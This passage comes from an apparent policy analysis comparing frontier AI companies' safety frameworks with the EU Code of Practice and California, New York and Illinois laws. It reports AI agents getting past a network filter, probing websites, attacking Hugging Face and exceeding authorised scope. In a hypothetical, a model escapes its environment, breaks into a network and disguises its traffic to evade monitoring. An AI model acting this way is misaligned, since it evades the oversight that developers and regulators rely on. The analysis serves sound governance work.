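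The document is also narrower in scope than the Code. OpenAI applies it to models it has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. The Code's rule on proceeding covers development and internal use in general. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Act has no such figures, and a company that treated them as a minimum would miss harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination.

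In one respect, both companies' thresholds are stricter than they look, because they compare a model with the technology of a fixed year. OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021 would. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A baseline that moved with the market would raise the threshold, because a model would seem to add little danger as long as competitors sold equally dangerous ones.

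Automated research has proved harder to define. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the pace means two years of progress in one, so the gain becomes:

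9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross this second line, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasons that such a trend will probably continue without speeding up. Anthropic's research could therefore come to depend heavily on AI without crossing the line.

The other three companies differ from the Code in other ways:

| Company and version | Thresholds | Main point of comparison with the Code |
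|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels below them | Outside parties take part "where required or appropriate" |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | Catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control | Manipulation is not among its three areas |
| xAI (August 2025) | The final text omits the specific capability thresholds of an earlier draft | The Code requires capability tiers for the four specified risks |

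Google DeepMind has moved towards the Code. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the Tracked Capability Levels trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Every Security Goal under the Code must include those two groups.

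Meta has also widened its framework, adding loss of control in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and now publishes an accompanying Safety & Preparedness Report. The previous version had an unusually plain rule that Meta would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk.

xAI's change went the other way. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft, and the final text a month later had no such thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. But outsiders lost the standard they could have used to judge the model. xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so the Framework it gives the AI Office needs measurable tiers whatever its voluntary text contains.

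By July 2026, all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

### Two studies of what companies promise

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the Code's third draft companies already claimed to do. For each measure under the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, they looked for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including frontier safety frameworks and model cards. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

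This weakens the claim that the Code asks for things nobody in the industry does, but it doesn't show that those companies would comply. A passage can be relevant to a measure and still promise much less than the measure requires, and Stelling and colleagues say their work does not indicate legal compliance. Five companies may also be a minority of those they studied. The comparison covers only the third draft, which had 16 commitments, while the final Code has ten.

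*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Lily Stelling also led, measured how strong the promises are. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and two others checked the results for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally:

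| Company | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Cohere came last with 8 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best provision for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to a lack of methods. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions would total 75 per cent.

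The Code sets requirements in several of the areas where companies scored lowest. No company scored above 10 per cent for looking for new kinds of risk, which the Code requires them to do by searching for further risks and running open-ended tests. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point only because it scored higher on governance. On average across the other three areas, OpenAI leads by 33 per cent to 29. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

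The scores are also low because SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark, taken from industries with decades of practice. That benchmark is similar to the Code but not identical, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not measure the share of its Article 55 duties that it met.

Neither study can show what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company may have strong internal practices but describe them badly. SaferAI scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so even a company that keeps its commitments can score well with a threshold so high that no model will reach it in time.

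The texts have changed too. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since rewritten the part that attracted most attention.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed this commitment.

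The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because Williams and Freund found an exception in each version. At first, Anthropic could relax its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global disaster. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is much more likely.

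Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had not yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that its models had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

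The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. RAND's fourth security level, for example, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
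| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises do not cover the situation that worried Anthropic, in which a competitor has an equally powerful model and weak safeguards. In that case, the company would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. The promises in the first two rows also apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, so they would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a new biological weapon.

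In return, Anthropic promised to be more open. It publishes goals for its safety work and reports on whether it meets them. In its Risk Reports, it must explain why it is going ahead with its models and acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

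Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in exchange. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

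### Whether a signatory can follow both

Anthropic has signed the Code, whose Measure 4.2 forbids a company from proceeding while the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's voluntary policy contains no promise to stop, but the two texts are compatible on paper because the policy never requires the company to proceed. Anthropic can comply with both by stopping.

Anthropic also keeps its legal duties out of its voluntary policy. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said was for a new Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". That document covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, with tiers for each, and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't mention manipulation, which a Framework under the Code must cover, or a rule for stopping. As a signatory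 to the Code, Anthropic must follow the stopping rule in Measure 4.2 whether or not it repeats that rule in its own framework.

OpenAI similarly separates its voluntary framework from its legal document. OpenAI (2026) calls the voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and uses the legal document to explain how its practices fit the law. When OpenAI revised the voluntary framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The legal document does not include this exception.

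The conflict would arise in practice if a company concluded that its model was too dangerous in itself but added little to the danger from other models. Suppose competitors' models already lead to 0.1 major cyberattacks a year. Releasing Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, without filters would add only 0.01, because most criminals would otherwise use a competitor's model. Tern is within its developer's limit of 0.05 if the developer counts only the attacks Tern adds, but exceeds it if the developer counts all the attacks that criminals would carry out with Tern, which it put at 0.1 a year.

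If ten companies in turn each add 0.01, the total doubles to 0.2 attacks a year, even though each stayed within its limit. The AI Office therefore has reason to accept such arguments only in exceptional cases, although one company's refusal to release might have prevented very little.

Anthropic's Risk Reports could make this problem visible. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that a model posed high absolute risk and defended its use by pointing to competitors, but wrote in its Model Report to the AI Office that the risk was acceptable, the Office could ask it to reconcile the two. A company that wrote only the confidential Model Report would not face that question. The AI Office should therefore avoid treating companies that voluntarily disclose high risk more harshly than those that don't, or companies will stop being candid.

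A signatory could also avoid the choice by keeping the model off the EU market and continuing to develop it elsewhere under its voluntary policy. Measure 4.2 covers development too, but lawyers still dispute whether Article 55 applies to a model that its developer never releases in the EU.

### What companies did in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. OpenAI's legal framework describes the same cautious practice of treating a model as above a threshold unless the company can show that it is below. In September, the company confirmed the Critical designation and released Astra with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

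The voluntary threshold worked in that it changed how OpenAI released Astra. However, the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and the highest of the three cyber tiers in OpenAI's legal framework describes almost the same abilities as the Critical level that Astra reached. OpenAI therefore needs a fourth tier.

Both companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause.

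In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press (2026) linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

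On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. Measure 4.2 calls for a company to hold back a model in this way when it finds a risk unacceptable.

These decisions are good evidence that large developers will sometimes pause despite competitive pressure, which sceptics of voluntary frameworks had reason to doubt, but weaker evidence that the frameworks caused the pauses. Several pauses followed escapes and break-ins that had already embarrassed the companies, and the Commission had gained its power to impose fines on 2 August. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when it was safe to resume.

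#### Safety cases and the White House accord

Anthropic's policy also recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, and that independent third parties decide whether the argument is good enough. Engineers in other industries call this a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For AI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes arguments that the model cannot cause the harm from arguments that safeguards would stop it and arguments that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

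The Code already requires something similar in the Model Report, but a company can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to reply. Anthropic's proposal would be stricter if regulators required a favourable judgement before release. The proposal is a recommendation, so it does not bind Anthropic or anyone else.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible priorities, because SaferAI had found that governance was where companies lagged furthest behind their peers' best practice. The accord also includes Meta, which refused to sign the Code. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk only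 its reputation and the government's displeasure.

### The case for voluntary frameworks and for binding duties

A company can change its own framework quickly when it learns something new. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and in one it redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to fit the threat better. A legislature could not have done this that quickly, and an independent drafting process would have struggled to.

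Developers also know their models best and see dangers first. Anthropic's policy covers models that the company uses only internally. It requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. This requirement applies in both California and the EU, and it does not depend on how a court interprets the exclusion for research and testing. A voluntary commitment may be the clearest obligation covering a dangerous model that its developer never sells.

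Because companies can revise voluntary frameworks quickly, they can also weaken them easily. The same July revision that required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in its Risk Reports also ended the rule that all staff with ordinary clearance could read the complete versions. At least 200 employees must still have access. Anthropic recorded the change and explained that it needed to protect sensitive information as the company grew. SaferAI found that other companies had weakened commitments without a record or a clear justification. The Code requires both for every change to a Framework.

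Voluntary frameworks also don't cover companies that haven't published one. In SaferAI's review, six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither agreed to the commitments nor published a framework. Article 55 applies to any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

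The strongest argument for binding duties comes from Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. If stopping alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, a rule that makes its competitors stop too removes much of that disadvantage. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. In December 2025, two months before it openly abandoned one of its own commitments, Anthropic made part of this argument when it praised the Californian law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon commitments as competition grew.

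For now, Article 55 only partly solves this problem. Each company sets its own tiers, so two competitors can both obey Measure 4.2 and stop at different levels of danger, while a developer that stays out of the EU does not have to stop. Anthropic's policy calls for countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence, because developers could otherwise gain an advantage by working where regulators require less.

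## How the duties compare with state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the industry's voluntary practices into law. In each state, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the worst incidents to the authorities. The laws are much less detailed than the EU's Code on how to assess a risk, and none contains a rule like the Code's Measure 4.2, which forbids a company from proceeding when the risk is unacceptable.

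California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older summaries of it are unreliable because the state later rewrote the act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, cuts these to $1 million and $3 million.

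Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It copies much of the text of California's law and adds a mandatory audit.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Training compute | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
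| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Same | Same |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model | Company describes its use of third parties | Same | Annual compliance audit |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York |

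### Who is covered

All three states count compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so it is above the EU's threshold but outside all three state laws. It would need about 42 trillion training tokens, instead of 15 trillion, to reach the states' threshold.

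A company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but it does not need a framework. The penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face those fines.

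The EU has no revenue test, so a start-up with little income but a very capable model owes all four duties under Article 55. The Code does, however, let it use simpler procedures.

### A narrower idea of risk

The state laws concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

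- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The ransomware scenario for Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, would not meet the definition. Criminals direct those attacks, and the company expected damage of more than €100 million, which could be far below $1 billion. The definition also leaves out mass manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

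The laws exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A company can therefore discount an answer because anyone could find it in a textbook, but not just because a competitor's model also gives it. For information at least, the states have rejected the "marginal-risk" argument that some companies want the AI Office to accept.

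### What companies must publish

The published framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. California requires companies to describe how they "approach" these topics, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one, which gives New York a somewhat better argument against vague answers. Neither state requires the framework to include a safety margin, a forecast of future capabilities or a tier that no model has reached.

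A company that breaks its framework can be fined. If Tern's developer promised to install filters on any model that solved 30% of its test tasks, and then released such a model without them, California's attorney general could sue. But if the framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general would have trouble proving a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their most specific promises out of the framework. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

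With each new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the redacted text for five years.

Developers must publish more under these state laws than under the Code, which requires only summaries, and only where necessary. They give regulators less information, because no state receives anything like the EU's Model Report.

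The date when Illinois companies must start publishing transparency reports is uncertain. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives January 2028, but the statute sets that date for the framework and the audit, not the reports. The date matters little for a company that already publishes these reports for California.

### Models in internal use

The state laws are clearest on a company's internal use of its models, which is where Article 55 is most disputed. A company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company choose the alternative schedule, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to it.

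These summaries are confidential. They cover only assessments the company has made, so a company that rarely assesses internal use will have little to send. Even so, a state does not have to show that a model is on the market before asking about it, so it can ask about a model that the developer never intends to sell.

### Which incidents count

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

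1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

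If someone stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. Under the Code, it would have to report the theft within five days. The states go further than the EU on deception, because their fourth category doesn't require harm. The Code treats most cases of deception without harm as near misses, which have no deadline of their own.

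OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when California's SB 53 was already in force. On the published facts, the first three categories in the law's definition of an incident probably do not apply, since nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of damage above $1 billion. The fourth depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the hacking test was "designed to elicit" that deception. The definition could therefore exclude the attack.

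### One breach under four laws

Suppose Tern's developer has a stronger, unreleased model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer is based in California, had $2 billion in revenue last year, and uses the model to write and test its own software. On Monday 1 March 2027, staff learn that the model left its work environment over the weekend and broke into the network of a freight company with offices in Hamburg, New York and Chicago. It damaged booking records that will cost $40 million to restore, but nobody was hurt.

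At noon on Thursday 4 March, staff discover that the model had disguised its traffic as software updates to get past the company's monitoring.

| Law | Whom to tell | Deadline | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | AI Office | 6 March | Whether Article 55 covers an unreleased model |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 19 March | Whether the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
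| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Noon on 7 March | The same, and whether the law covers this model |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | Noon on 7 March | The same as in California |

The EU deadline runs from 1 March, when the company learned that its model was involved. The state deadlines probably run from 4 March, because the break-in alone fits none of the four categories. The damage is far below $1 billion and nobody was injured. Without the disguised traffic, the company might not have to report the incident to any of the three states.

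In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. In New York, they also start if the company formally determines that one has occurred. Delaying that determination would therefore gain the company no time. In this case, the 72 hours end on a Sunday.

The New York State Senate's text applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a model running entirely on servers in California attacked a computer in New York, the company could argue that the model was not operating in New York. The state could reply that the model's actions took effect there. The Illinois reporting section has no such limit.

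If the model had shut down a hospital and put patients in imminent danger, any state law that applied would have required the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It would be sensible for the freight company to report to all four jurisdictions by 6 March and explain the doubts. California and Illinois even encourage voluntary reports about models below their compute threshold.

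### Audits in Illinois and California

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and assesses its internal controls. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

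Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that neither California nor New York requires audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them annually, but only from 2030, to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final law dropped audits too, along with whistleblower protections.

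An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while an external evaluator under the Code tests the model. A company could therefore pass the audit with a weak framework, and an evaluator could find a dangerous ability without learning that managers had ignored the company's rules. A developer subject to both regimes would undergo both checks.

California has since begun to set up a voluntary system for auditing AI. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). They might still choose to, because if someone sues them over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not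 conclusive.

Like the Code, SB 813 requires assessors to have no operational or management dependence on the company. It is clearer than the Code about payment, which it expressly allows at reasonable market rates.

AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors. A version of the bill from before its final passage, published by CalMatters, required the registry by January 2029 and barred unregistered auditors from selling covered audits after that. If the final law kept that date, Illinois companies will need auditors a year before California's registry has to open. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

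### Penalties

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU and up to $1 million per violation in California, about 0.005% of its turnover. Fines for ten violations could reach $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois, where the limit per violation rises after the first.

In New York and Illinois, large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. None of the three states can order a model withdrawn or recalled, as the Commission can, so a large developer may worry more about publicity than about the fine.

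### Early results and federal pre-emption

Anthropic's compliance framework of December 2025 is an early example of the documents that SB 53 requires. Incident reports are harder to obtain because California exempts them from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's by January 2029.

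Federal law could displace all three state laws. In late 2025, the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order does not repeal a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass something similar, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The same month, members of both parties introduced a federal bill in the House, according to MLex.

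The states have also planned for federal reporting rules. California and New York may let companies follow an equivalent federal rule for incident reports instead of the state's. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. None of these provisions covers foreign law, so a report to the AI Office cannot replace a report to a state.

### Whether one set of documents is enough

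A developer can probably use one framework for all three states, since the ten topics are almost the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models throughout the country.

Using the same document for the EU is harder. A Framework written for the Code would cover most of the topics in the state laws, but a company that also used it as its state framework would have to publish it almost in full. The company might not want to reveal its forecasts or the details of its safety margins, and anything it published could become an enforceable promise in the United States. It could avoid much of this problem by writing a shared public core and a confidential supplement for the EU.

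| EU document | State counterpart | Can one text serve both? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published framework | Partly, with a confidential EU supplement |
| Model Report | Transparency report | No, but one system card could serve as the state report and the EU's public summary |
| Incident report | Critical safety incident report | The facts can be the same, but the company must file separately |
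| No direct equivalent | Illinois audit report | No, though the AI Office could ask to see it |

The company also has to distinguish the state definitions from the EU's, because the state laws' figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion are not a minimum under Article 55. OpenAI also uses these figures in its legal framework for the EU.

For each incident, a company could keep one internal record with the Code's nine items and use it to write the shorter state reports, which require little more than the date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies. The company would still need a lawyer to work out each deadline, because the same breach can become reportable on different days.
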